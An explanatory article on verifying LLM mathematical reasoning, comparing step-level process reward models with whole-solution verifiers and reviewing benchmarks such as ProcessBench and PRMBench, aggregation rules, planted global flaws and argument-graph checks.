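# Verifying whole arguments alongside step-level process rewards

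## How a solution can pass every step check and still be wrong

Large language models usually solve a mathematics problem by writing out a series of reasoning steps that ends in an answer. A verifier is a second model that grades the solution. Developers use these grades to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, and as the reward that the solving model learns to increase during training. One common type of verifier, the process reward model (PRM), scores each step, and a fixed rule combines the step scores into one score for the solution.

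Step scores locate an error more precisely than a single mark on the final answer. But checking each step alone can miss a global flaw, which is a defect in how the steps fit together or something the argument omits. Several research groups have built verifiers and reward schemes that try to catch global flaws by judging the whole argument as well as its steps.

### Scoring steps and scoring solutions

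A PRM takes the problem q, the steps so far and the current step, and returns a probability that the current step is correct. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes this as pₜ = PRM([q, x₁…xₜ₋₁], xₜ). *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) established the standard implementation, in which the model processes the solution once and outputs a score at the end of each step. The score for step 5 therefore depends only on the problem and steps 1 to 5.

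An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from one label per solution, usually whether the final answer matches a reference. It returns a single probability that the answer is right. Despite its name, an ORM takes every step as input and may detect signs of bad reasoning, but its training labels don't mark where an error is.

With a PRM, someone has to choose the aggregation, the rule that turns step scores into a solution score. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs beyond mathematics, defines the minimum, the last step's score and the average. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose solution A has four steps scoring 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.95, while solution B has ten steps that all score 0.93:

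| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.51 | 0.48 | A |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.93 | B |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.93 | A |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.93 | B |

The product favours A despite its doubtful third step, because B's ten steps lower its product. Lightman and colleagues mention this slight bias against longer solutions, though in their tests switching from the product to the minimum reduced performance by only 0.6 of a percentage point. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise found little difference between using the last step and the product to choose among eight solutions. Average accuracies were 24.7% and 23.7% respectively with one small solving model, and 42.1% with both rules for a larger one.

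The right rule for combining a PRM's step scores depends on what the scores mean. To avoid paying human labellers, many developers use Monte Carlo estimation: they have a model finish the solution several times from a given step, then label the step by whether, or how often, the completions reach the right answer. A score learned from these labels forecasts whether the solution will succeed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that multiplying these forecasts makes little sense because they depend on one another. They found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained this way, while the product and minimum worked better with labels from humans or a judging language model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) also found the last step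 best with Monte Carlo labels, and noted that this amounts to using the PRM as an ORM. The PRM still beat an actual ORM. The paper suggests this is because training on steps teaches the model better internal representations, a benefit separate from checking steps at the time of use.

None of these rules adds information about how the steps relate. Each uses only the step scores, so a flaw that doesn't affect any of them won't affect the total either.

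The classic PRM and ORM are discriminative, meaning they output only a score. A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its checking before giving a verdict, and developers can read a score from the probability it assigns to a word such as "correct" at the point of decision. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained one that still works step by step. In one of the paper's examples, the solution computes the surface area of a 4 by 2 by 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. The verifier recomputes 2(8 + 8 + 4) = 40 and passes step 1. Step 2 claims that the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones. The verifier works through the geometry again, considers another approach and then passes the step. The remaining two steps follow from that. With written checking, a verifier that judges one step wrong becomes more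 likely to judge later steps wrong too, a side effect that Khalifa and colleagues call step label interference.

A generative verifier can also skip the step labels and return one verdict on the complete solution. Any verifier that does this, including an ORM, is a whole-solution verifier, whether or not it also writes a critique.

All of these models can be used for best-of-N selection, in which the solving model samples N solutions and the one with the highest verifier score is kept. A common variant adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and keeps the answer with the largest total. Researchers usually report how often the chosen answer is right, so a flawed argument that reaches the right answer counts as a success.

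Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI also used best-of-N to argue for PRMs in 2023. Their labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and in most cases stopped at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Using their PRM to choose among 1,860 solutions per problem gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 competition problems, a higher share than using an ORM or a majority vote. The large PRM and ORM were trained on different data, but the PRM also did better in a smaller controlled comparison. The score counted only final answers, so it does not show how many of the chosen arguments were sound.

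### A worked example: √(x + 3) = x − 3

Suppose the task is to solve √(x + 3) = x − 3 over the real numbers. A typical solution runs as follows.

1. Square both sides: x + 3 = (x − 3)².
2. Expand the right side: x + 3 = x² − 6x + 9.
3. Collect terms: x² − 7x + 6 = 0.
4. Factor: (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0.
5. So x = 1 or x = 6.

Each line follows from the one before. Equal numbers have equal squares, the next three lines are routine algebra, and a product is zero only if one of its factors is. If a PRM scored every line 0.99, the minimum score would be 0.99 and the product would be 0.95.

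Substituting x = 6 into the original equation gives √9 = 3 on the left and 6 − 3 = 3 on the right, so 6 is a solution. Substituting x = 1 gives √4 = 2 on the left and 1 − 3 = −2 on the right, so 1 is not a solution.

The steps assume that x satisfies the equation and derive what must then be true of it, which proves only that every solution lies in the set {1, 6}. To answer the question of which numbers are solutions, the argument must also show that each member of the set satisfies the equation. Every step from line 5 back to line 1 is reversible, but the squaring is not. From x + 3 = (x − 3)², it follows only that √(x + 3) equals the absolute value of x − 3, which is the same as x − 3 only when x is at least 3. One more line would repair the solution, either by substituting both candidates into the original equation or by noting at the start that a square root is never negative, so x ≥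 3.

No line here is false, and the missing line has no score because the solver never wrote it. If the solver submits "1 and 6", comparing that with the reference answer reveals the mistake. The comparison doesn't help when the task is to prove a statement, or when the solver drops 1 without giving a reason and happens to submit the right answer.

### Kinds of global flaw

Reading an implication in both directions is one of several ways in which locally acceptable steps can add up to a bad argument:

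- **Omitted case.** A proof that n² + n is even for every integer n treats only even n.
- **Circular support.** The proof of lemma A cites lemma B, and the proof of lemma B cites lemma A.
- **Contradiction between distant steps.** Step 3 fixes n as even for the whole argument, and step 30 writes n = 2k + 1.
- **One-way implication read as two-way.** The solver reports x = 1 as a solution because every solution must be 1 or 6.
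- **Proof of something else.** The task asks for infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 3, and the solution proves that there are infinitely many primes.

Long proofs have more places for such flaws to occur. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many AI agents work on research mathematics. The system first reviews the parts of a proof separately, then has another verifier read the assembled document as one argument. The paper warns that plausible sections can still fail together because one section uses a result under the wrong assumptions or a definition changes between sections. The final proof may also state a claim without the condition under which a local review accepted it.

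### If every step follows, so does the conclusion

Defenders of step-wise grading have a good answer to this. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) treats a reasoning chain as correct if every step is correct, and counts a logical step as correct only if a reader can infer it from the steps before.

Under that strict standard, valid steps combine into a valid argument. Let G be the givens and s₁, …, sₙ the steps. Suppose each sᵢ follows from G and the earlier steps, meaning that no situation makes all of those premises true and sᵢ false. In any situation where G holds, s₁ holds, so s₂ holds, and so on up to sₙ. The givens alone therefore guarantee the conclusion.

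Most of the flaws listed above therefore involve a faulty step. In the proof about n² + n, the line "hence for every integer" does not follow from the even case. Two contradictory steps cannot both follow from consistent givens. In a circular argument, some step relies on a claim that no earlier step has established. In the square-root example, "x is 1 or 6" follows but "the solutions are 1 and 6" does not, so a strict grader would reject the last line if it used the second wording. The exception is a proof of the wrong statement, where every step, including the last, can be valid.

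Some experimental evidence supports this reply. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged, 10 of them invalid. A baseline that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10. An agent that checked each deduction separately, and traced the outside results it relied on, rejected all 10, but it also failed to verify 3 of the valid proofs. A difference of two proofs is weak evidence, and the adversarial proofs received extra passes, so more computation may explain part of the gain. Still, the result suggests that reading a proof as a whole is not the only way to find subtle errors.

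Global flaws get past step-wise graders because real graders fall short of the strict standard. Some use too little context. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, report the criticism that discriminative verifiers often treat steps as independent. Even a PRM that reads all the earlier steps has no access to the later ones. If a solution finishes case 1 and stops, the PRM has no reason to mark down the last step, since case 2 could still follow, and there is no later step to mark down instead. Temporary assumptions cause a similar difficulty. A step inside "suppose n is even" is valid only while that supposition lasts, so the grader has to track where it ends.

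Other graders judge whether a step sounds right, which is easier than judging whether it follows. Lightman and colleagues give an example of a wrong solution that their PRM failed to catch. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes. It then says that five colours give five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, and answers 1/6. But Bob now has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, and returning either one makes the bags match, so there are 10 favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The step about five colours is plausible on its own, but it conflicts with a step shortly before it, which counts all six balls in Bob's bag as distinct.

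Monte Carlo labels encourage this leniency. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, a step counts as correct if any one of eight completions reaches the right answer, so a false step is labelled correct if the model recovers from it even once. They also found that four publicly released PRMs gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that those models had shifted towards judging the answer.

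A third weakness is that the grader may never compare the conclusion with the question, even if it checks every step perfectly. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes this danger for proof assistants, programs such as Lean that check formal proofs mechanically. Translating an ordinary proof into formal language can drop an assumption, reverse an implication or substitute a different, provable statement, so that Lean correctly certifies a proof of the wrong claim.

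The reply leaves two possible explanations when a whole-solution verifier beats a PRM. The verifier may have caught an error that no step check could catch, or the PRM may have been bad at checking steps, in which case a stricter step checker might have done as well.

### Sound solutions that fail

A strict step-wise grader is more likely to reject a sound solution the longer it is, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, its errors are independent, and a single flag is enough to reject a solution. A sound 40-step solution then passes with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45, so the grader rejects it about 55% of the time. It rejects a sound 10-step solution 18% of the time. To reject only 5% of sound 40-step solutions, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.13% per step. There is also a formal theorem about this dependence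 on solution length.

Real errors tend to cluster on difficult passages instead of occurring independently, which reduces the effect. But the error rate per step can be higher than 2%. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects solutions in which experts looked for the first wrong step, and Zhang and colleagues tested their own PRMs on them. Their 7-billion-parameter PRM passed 96.4% of the sound solutions to grade-school problems and 83.0% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. The sound Omni-MATH solutions average 7.4 steps. If errors were independent, a false rejection rate of 17% over that length would mean roughly 2.5% per step.

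A developer can lower the alarm rate by making the grader flag only steps with worse scores, but this lets more flawed solutions through. Giving one verdict on the whole solution creates only one chance of a false alarm, rather than one at each step, though that chance isn't necessarily small.

### ProcessBench and the first wrong step

ProcessBench has become a common test of step checking. It contains 3,400 cases: 400 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 1,000 each from the harder MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and the verifier has to give the index of the earliest wrong step in each, or −1 if it finds none. Up to five experts labelled each solution, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% on which no three agreed. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier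 that flags nothing scores zero.

One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and ends with 28 instead of 152. The label marks the false identity, an error that any grader who knows the correct identity can catch from the step alone.

Among the dataset's solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a reasoning error in 3.5% for GSM8K and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. PRMs were poor at finding these errors. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 such solutions. In the Omni-MATH ones, a PRM trained on PRM800K located the wrong step 28.2% of the time, and their own largest PRM did so 64.5% of the time. On the full benchmark, the best PRM that Zheng and colleagues tested reached an F1 of 56.5, compared with 87.9 for o1-mini, a general reasoning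 model from 2024 that they prompted to act as a critic.

It is impossible to tell from the labels how many of the missed errors were global. Zheng and colleagues count missing conditions and missing justifications as errors, but they did not ask annotators to record the type of error because they considered classifying errors intractable. Each label is also the index of a single step, which suits some flaws badly. An omission does not occur at any particular step. In the square-root solution, an annotator would probably mark the last line, and an arithmetic slip on that line would get the same label. A contradiction involves two steps, but the label identifies only one of them.

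Steps after the first error are left unlabelled, since a later step can be valid algebra performed on a wrong value. Other datasets use different rules. Jacovi and colleagues treat the correctness of a logical step that follows an incorrect one as undefined. *Hard2Verify* (2025) instructs annotators to mark a step wrong if it relies in any way on an earlier wrong step, and also counts failure to cover a case as a step error. Whether step-wise grading misses an omitted case thus depends partly on the labelling instructions.

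In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), experts mark the first fatal error in a proof, list local defects that leave it repairable, and explain the problem in a comment. A tester can use the comment to check whether a verifier found the fault or guessed that the proof was bad. ProcessBench's labels give only the index of the first error, so a verifier can name the right step for the wrong reason and still get full credit. For this reason, some researchers plant flaws of a known kind and count how many a PRM detects.

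## Tests with planted contradictions, circular arguments and missing conditions

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, tested PRMs on solutions with planted flaws, including circular reasoning, contradictions between steps and missing conditions.

### How PRMBench plants its flaws

Song and colleagues started from fully correct solutions in PRM800K. For each category, they gave GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, a definition of the defect and asked it to alter the solution so that it contained the defect but still looked plausible. GPT-4o could change the question, rewrite steps or add new ones. It also returned an explanation of its changes and a list of the steps that were now wrong, which became the label. Five volunteers checked 10% of the cases and judged more than 92% of the alterations correct.

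The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. Eight categories have about 750 cases each, and the ninth contains 165 correct solutions that test for false alarms.

One of the paper's examples of a missing condition resembles the square-root problem. The original problem was |x − 3| = 5, which has the solutions 8 and −2. GPT-4o changed the equation to (√(x − 3))² = 5. The altered solution rewrites this as |x − 3| = 5 and again gives 8 and −2, although x = −2 would require the square root of −5.

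### Scores by type of flaw

The benchmark's main measure, PRMScore, combines two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong steps. The published figures match a plain average of the two. The table compares two PRMs from Zhang and colleagues' Qwen series with two general models that Song and colleagues prompted to score each step. The human scores come from volunteers who graded 50 cases per category.

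| Planted defect | Qwen PRM, 7B | Qwen PRM, 72B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 49.0 | 50.4 | 57.0 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| Circular logic | 55.1 | 58.8 | 62.4 | 63.8 | 81.7 |
| Counterfactual claim | 71.8 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| Contradiction between steps | 67.3 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| Rule from the wrong domain | 66.3 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 81.3 |
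| Confident false claim | 78.5 | 78.6 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Missing condition | 57.6 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Deceptive claim | 69.1 | 71.2 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| None (correct solutions) | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 96.2 |
| Overall | 65.5 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 83.8 |

The larger PRM and the two general models score within three points of one another overall. The PRM does worst on redundancy, circular logic and missing conditions.

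PRMScore can make a weak grader look better than it is, because most steps are correct. One small general model caught 0.8% of the wrong steps in the missing-condition cases and still scored 45.6. It is more informative to look separately at the share of wrong steps that a model catches and the share of correct steps that it passes:

| Planted defect | Qwen PRM, 72B: caught / passed | GPT-4o: caught / passed | Gemini 2.0 Thinking: caught / passed |
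|---|---|---|---|
| Circular logic | 22.8% / 94.3% | 66.2% / 65.4% | 44.0% / 82.8% |
| Contradiction between steps | 54.5% / 91.6% | 74.3% / 84.3% | 68.5% / 87.6% |
| Missing condition | 24.1% / 93.8% | 34.7% / 88.8% | 28.0% / 90.5% |
| Counterfactual claim | 50.6% / 93.2% | 55.4% / 88.8% | 55.5% / 89.8% |

GPT-4o catches almost three times as many circular steps as the PRM, but it rejects about a third of the correct steps in those solutions. Averaging the share of flawed steps caught and the share of correct steps accepted accounts for this difference in strictness. On that average, GPT-4o leads the PRM by about 7 points on circular logic, 6 on contradictions and 3 on missing conditions, and the two are level on counterfactual claims.

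That looks like an advantage on flaws that involve several steps, and the general models may well benefit from seeing the whole solution. But GPT-4o also leads by about 6 points on rules taken from the wrong domain, which are usually errors within a single step, and it differs from the PRM in its training and instructions. Song and colleagues define circular logic as a form of redundancy, and the general models were told to score each step for redundancy as well as validity. A PRM trained to penalise errors is unlikely to mark down a step that is true but repetitive, and the 72B model caught only 5.4% of redundant steps.

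Further training can remove much of a PRM's disadvantage. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that after three rounds of further training on 12,000 paired examples, the 7B Qwen PRM's score rose from 55.0 to 63.2 on circular logic, slightly above GPT-4o's, and from 57.7 to 61.9 on missing conditions. Its score on contradictions barely changed. The model still graded individual steps, so at least part of its original weakness came from its training.

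Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, ran PRMBench on the newer models o4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. They report results for three broad groups of 200 cases, so their figures don't isolate contradictions, circular arguments or missing conditions. The models caught 39–65% of wrong steps in the group that combines redundancy with circular logic, 68–72% in the group that combines contradictions with various false claims, and 48–49% in the group that includes missing conditions. These are lightweight models, so the strongest models of 2026 may do considerably better.

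Ling and colleagues also tested whether telling the models the correct final answer would help them find the faulty steps. It made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. The models may already have been able to work out many of the answers, but knowing the answer evidently wasn't enough.

PRMBench scores are also a poor guide to how well a PRM selects answers. Song and colleagues used seven PRMs to choose among eight solutions to problems from MATH and OlympiadBench, and found almost no relation between the PRMs' ranking on this task and their ranking on PRMBench. Math-Shepherd, an early PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, scored only 47.0 on PRMBench, yet it chose the right answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the 7B Qwen PRM. All seven PRMs were within 2.4 points of one another on selection, so their ranking on that task may be mostly noise. Even so, a small gain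 in best-of-N accuracy is poor evidence that a verifier has become better at finding planted flaws.

### How global are these flaws?

Every planted flaw in PRMBench belongs to at least one step, because the instructions required GPT-4o to list at least one wrong step and to choose only from the steps it had modified. If it had only deleted a necessary line, there would have been no modified step to label.

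Many of the contradictions are also visible locally. In the paper's example, the problem states that x² − x − 1 = 0 and asks for x³ − 2x + 1. Step 5 correctly replaces x² with x + 1. The altered step 8 then begins "Incorrectly substitute" and uses x² = x − 1. Even if the word "incorrectly" were removed, a grader could reject this step by comparing it with the equation in the problem, without referring to step 5. This may be why the 72B PRM catches contradictions about as often as counterfactual claims.

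The circular example uses the same problem. Step 8 assumes that the answer is 2, the next steps substitute x² = x + 1, and step 12 concludes that 2 is correct. This flaw is more global because a grader has to notice that the conclusion rests on an assumption made four steps earlier, but it is also less serious than it looks. The substitution reduces the assumed equation to x² − x − 1 = 0, which the problem gives, and every line of the algebra is reversible, so the steps prove the answer when read in reverse order.

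The missing-condition example comes closest to a true global flaw. The equation (√(x − 3))² = 5 implies |x − 3| = 5, but the converse is false. A strict grader could still object to the opening step for treating the two equations as equivalent. Missing conditions are also not always hard for PRMs. In a companion set of science problems, the 72B PRM scored between 72.9 and 75.5 in this category, compared with 60.3 in mathematics.

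PRMBench therefore shows that PRMs often miss some flaws that involve several steps. It does not test whether a whole-solution verifier would catch them, because every model in the comparison had to grade individual steps.

### Planted defects in argument graphs

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested a model on flaws in explicit structure. An argument graph represents statements as nodes and uses arrows to show which statements support or attack others. The researchers took 112 short texts for which people had already drawn complete graphs, each with three to ten nodes. They then made altered copies with one defect each:

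- **Removed field.** A required entry is missing from the record of a statement or argument.
- **Duplicate identifier.** Two items have the same identifier.
- **Dangling reference.** An arrow refers to an item that doesn't exist.
- **Cycle of support.** A chain of supporting arrows leads back to where it started.

Only the cycle is a fully global flaw, because each arrow can look reasonable until someone follows the whole chain. Finding a duplicate or dangling reference requires comparing two items, and a missing field is visible in a single item.

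Gemini 3.7 Flash, a language model, reviewed each of the 404 altered graphs and 112 originals three times. The researchers compared the model with a deterministic program that checks for required fields, follows the arrows and confirms that every statement occurs in the source text.

| Defect | Altered graphs | Caught by the model in at least one run | Caught in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
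| Removed field | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Duplicate identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Dangling reference | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Cycle of support | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The model detected cycles about as reliably as missing fields. Bąba and Chudziak suggest this is because the graphs were small, since other researchers have found that models get worse at detecting cycles as graphs get larger.

The model's weakness was false rejection. It objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%). With so few graphs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. The model also changed its verdict between identical runs on 6.2% of the correct graphs. It objected more often to graphs with exceptions, which are statements that block an argument. It sometimes treated an exception as support for the argument, although the prompt had explained the convention.

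Bąba and Chudziak argue that this makes the model unsuitable as a gate, meaning a check that decides by itself whether a graph goes forward. A gate that rejects one correct graph in ten sends good work back for revision, however many defects it catches. The share of rejections that are mistaken depends on how common defects are. If 100 of 1,000 graphs were defective, then at the rates in the study the model would reject about 98 of these and 88 of the 900 correct graphs, so almost half of its rejections would be mistakes. The program gives the same verdict every time and takes about a millisecond, while the model takes nearly three seconds. Bąba and Chudziak would run the program first and use the model only for questions that no exact check can settle, such as whether the graph reflects the meaning of the text.

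The program's perfect score follows from the design, though, because the planted defects were violations of the rules it checks. It misses any defect its rules don't cover. When the same model added details to the correct graphs, it gave 27 arguments an invalid type, and the program accepted them all because its rules didn't list the valid types.

An ordinary written proof has no ready-made graph, so someone must first extract the dependencies from the prose, and an extraction error could hide a cycle or create a false one. The study shows that a model can find circular support in a small, explicit graph, but it did not test circular arguments in prose or include a step-level grader for comparison.

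### A direct test

Neither study tests for the same global flaws with both a step-level grader and a whole-solution verifier built on the same model. A direct comparison would need flawed solutions in which every step is acceptable given the problem and the earlier steps.

One way to make these tests is to change the question and leave the solution alone. The five lines about √(x + 3) = x − 3 fully complete the task "show that any solution must be 1 or 6", but not the task "find all solutions". The steps are identical, so a verifier can only tell the two cases apart by comparing the argument with the question.

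Tests can also be made by deleting part of a solution. In *StrictPRMBench*, Pengfei Zheng (2026) removes a single step and leaves the remaining text unchanged. Some of the deleted steps are necessary to the argument, and others are redundant. The experiment compares rules for combining step scores. Multiplying the scores favours shorter solutions, so deleting one of five steps that each score 0.95 raises the product from 0.77 to 0.81, unless the PRM marks down a later step because of the gap. The geometric mean, which corrects the product for the number of steps, stays at 0.95. Zheng rescored edited solutions in pools of 32 candidates, using seven scoring models on two sets of problems. In all 14 combinations of model and problem set, the edit changed the winning candidate more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The difference was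 much smaller for the Qwen PRM. Zheng notes that a changed choice does not necessarily mean the chosen reasoning is worse. But a step-level grader could lose a direct test because of its aggregation rule, so researchers should fix a suitable rule in advance.

Mathematicians would then have to confirm that the flaws are global. One group would judge each step after seeing only the problem and the earlier steps, and a second group would read the complete solution. The test would keep only solutions in which the first group accepts every step but the second group rejects the whole.

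It would also need three controls: untouched solutions, solutions with a harmless edit, and solutions with an ordinary local error. The harmless edits show whether a verifier is reacting to signs of editing. The local errors show how well it checks solutions in general, and could come from PRMBench or Socratic-PRMBench. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that Socratic-PRMBench groups nearly three thousand flawed solutions into six error patterns.

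The verifiers should share a base model, training solutions and computing budget. *ScalePRM* (2025) offers a partial template, with three generative verifiers that return one verdict on the answer, a verdict on each step, or a written rationale and verdict for each step. For the direct test, the single verdict would have to concern the soundness of the argument, not the answer. Three versions would be useful:

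- **Step by step.** The verifier sees the solution only up to the step it is grading.
- **Steps in full context.** It sees the complete solution but still grades each step.
- **Whole solution.** It sees the complete solution and gives one verdict.

Researchers would set each version to reject the same share of sound solutions, for example 5%, and then compare how many flawed ones it catches. If the whole-solution version leads by 20 points on global flaws but has no lead on local errors, that would be evidence that judging the whole argument helps as its supporters claim, whereas a 20-point lead on both would mean it is a better checker in general. If the second version does as well as the whole-solution version, the benefit comes from seeing the later steps, and a single verdict adds nothing.

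Such a test would need to be fairly large. With 200 solutions of each type and catch rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the two leads is about 14 percentage points if the samples are independent. Testing every version on the same solutions would usually reduce this margin. Written critiques would also help, by showing why a verifier rejected a solution. A verifier that rejects the square-root solution for a non-existent algebra mistake has not found the missing check.

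## Four kinds of reward model compared on the same solutions

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares four verifiers trained on the same base models and scoring the same solutions: a discriminative ORM, a discriminative PRM, a generative ORM and a generative PRM. In mathematics, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as in earlier work. Across 14 subjects, the two discriminative models were level, and the generative ORM chose the right answer most often. The test solutions had no labels for global flaws, so the scores alone don't explain why the generative ORM did best.

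### How the four models learn and score

The discriminative ORM trains with binary cross-entropy loss. If p is the probability it assigns to a solution being right, the loss is −log p for a right solution and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. When p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the solution is right and 2.30 if it is wrong.

The discriminative PRM is trained with the same kind of loss at each step, averaged over the steps up to and including the first wrong one. Training ignores later steps, on the assumption that everything after an error is also wrong. At test time, the solution's score is its lowest step score.

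The generative models learn from written critiques, which Lee and colleagues generated with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. For the generative ORM, they kept a critique only if its verdict matched the solution's known label. They then trained the verifier to predict the remaining critiques token by token, minimizing the average of −log of the probability it gave each token.

The generative PRM is trained in the same way but on a different kind of critique, following the recipe of Khalifa and colleagues. QwQ-32B marks each step as correct or incorrect and stops at the first incorrect one. The critique ends with a verdict on the solution, "Yes" if every step was marked correct and "No" otherwise. A critique is kept only if all of its marks agree with the step labels.

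Both generative models get their score from that last word:

score(x) ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ p(Yes | x, vᵢ)

Here x is the problem with its solution, and v₁ to v_M are critiques that the verifier samples. The probability of "Yes" is its share of the total probability of "Yes" and "No". If three critiques give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is 0.6. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 critiques per solution in mathematics and 10 in the other tests.

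The generative ORM also checks individual steps. It is prompted to grade the solution by "verifying correctness step by step" before giving one verdict. In a training example from law, a shopper sees a display case about to fall on a stranger, and the solution rules out several options before concluding that she has no duty to act. The critique goes through these eliminations one at a time, considers whether some jurisdictions would impose a duty, and then answers "Yes". The two generative models therefore differ mainly in their labels and in whether they stop at the first error.

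### Results in mathematics and in 14 subjects

For mathematics, Lee and colleagues trained base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on PRM800K. They trained the ORMs on whether every step was correct, because the human step labels made that possible, but tested all four verifiers on whether the final answer was right. When choosing among 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, and the smaller discriminative ORM did worse than a majority vote. Both generative models beat the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM. Its lead was larger on the two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench.

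The wider test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, wrote 84,098 training solutions to 5,750 questions. A larger Llama model, which had the correct answers, marked the first bad step in each solution. It was told to count a step as bad if it was wrong, off-topic or hard to verify. The main base model for the verifiers had 14 billion parameters.

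For each of five solving models, every verifier then chose one of 16 solutions to each of 2,063 test questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers. The last column shows how often at least one of the 16 solutions was right, which is the most any verifier could achieve.

| Solving model | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Any of 16 right |
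|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The generative ORM leads the next-best verifier by 2 to 5 points in every row. The two discriminative models score within a point of each other, which suggests that a single verdict on the whole solution is not better in itself. If it were, the discriminative ORM should have had a clear lead over the other discriminative model.

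Whether the generative PRM is competitive depends on the number of candidate solutions, although Lee and colleagues call it uncompetitive. With four candidates, it trails both discriminative models in all five cases. With 16, it averages 65.5%, compared with 65.6% for the discriminative ORM and 65.4% for the discriminative PRM. Poor tuning doesn't seem to explain its position, because changing the learning rate or the number of trainable weights raised its accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

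The same verifiers also scored solutions to questions from outside MMLU-Pro. The generative ORM was best on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). On MedQA (medical exam questions) and LEXam (law exam questions), both generative models clearly beat the discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on these two benchmarks when SmolLM3-3B wrote the solutions and matched it when Gemma-2-9B did.

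This accuracy requires more computing time. The generative ORM took 0.0571 seconds to score one solution, over 100 times as long as either discriminative model, which took 0.0005 seconds. The generative PRM took 0.0306 seconds. However, the generative ORM needs fewer candidates. When choosing among eight solutions, it beat every other verifier choosing among 16, for all five solving models.

Some of its advantage may come from answering the question itself. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model can often solve a multiple-choice question and compare its answer with the one in the solution. Khalifa and colleagues saw untrained verifiers solve the problem from scratch when prompted to check a solution. Such a verifier can pick the right answer without finding any flaw in the argument. Measuring how often the same base model answers the questions correctly on its own would give a baseline for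 this effect.

### Does step-wise error grow with length?

Lee and colleagues propose two causes for the PRMs' difficulties, one of which is that errors accumulate over long solutions. They support this explanation with theorems about the logarithm of the score.

Suppose the PRM's score is the product of its step probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the error in the log score is the sum of the errors at each step. Each step's error has a systematic part and a random part. The theorem makes three assumptions about the random parts:

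- Their average variance is at least σ².
- Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated.
- Errors within k steps of each other can partly cancel, but their covariance is never below −ρ.

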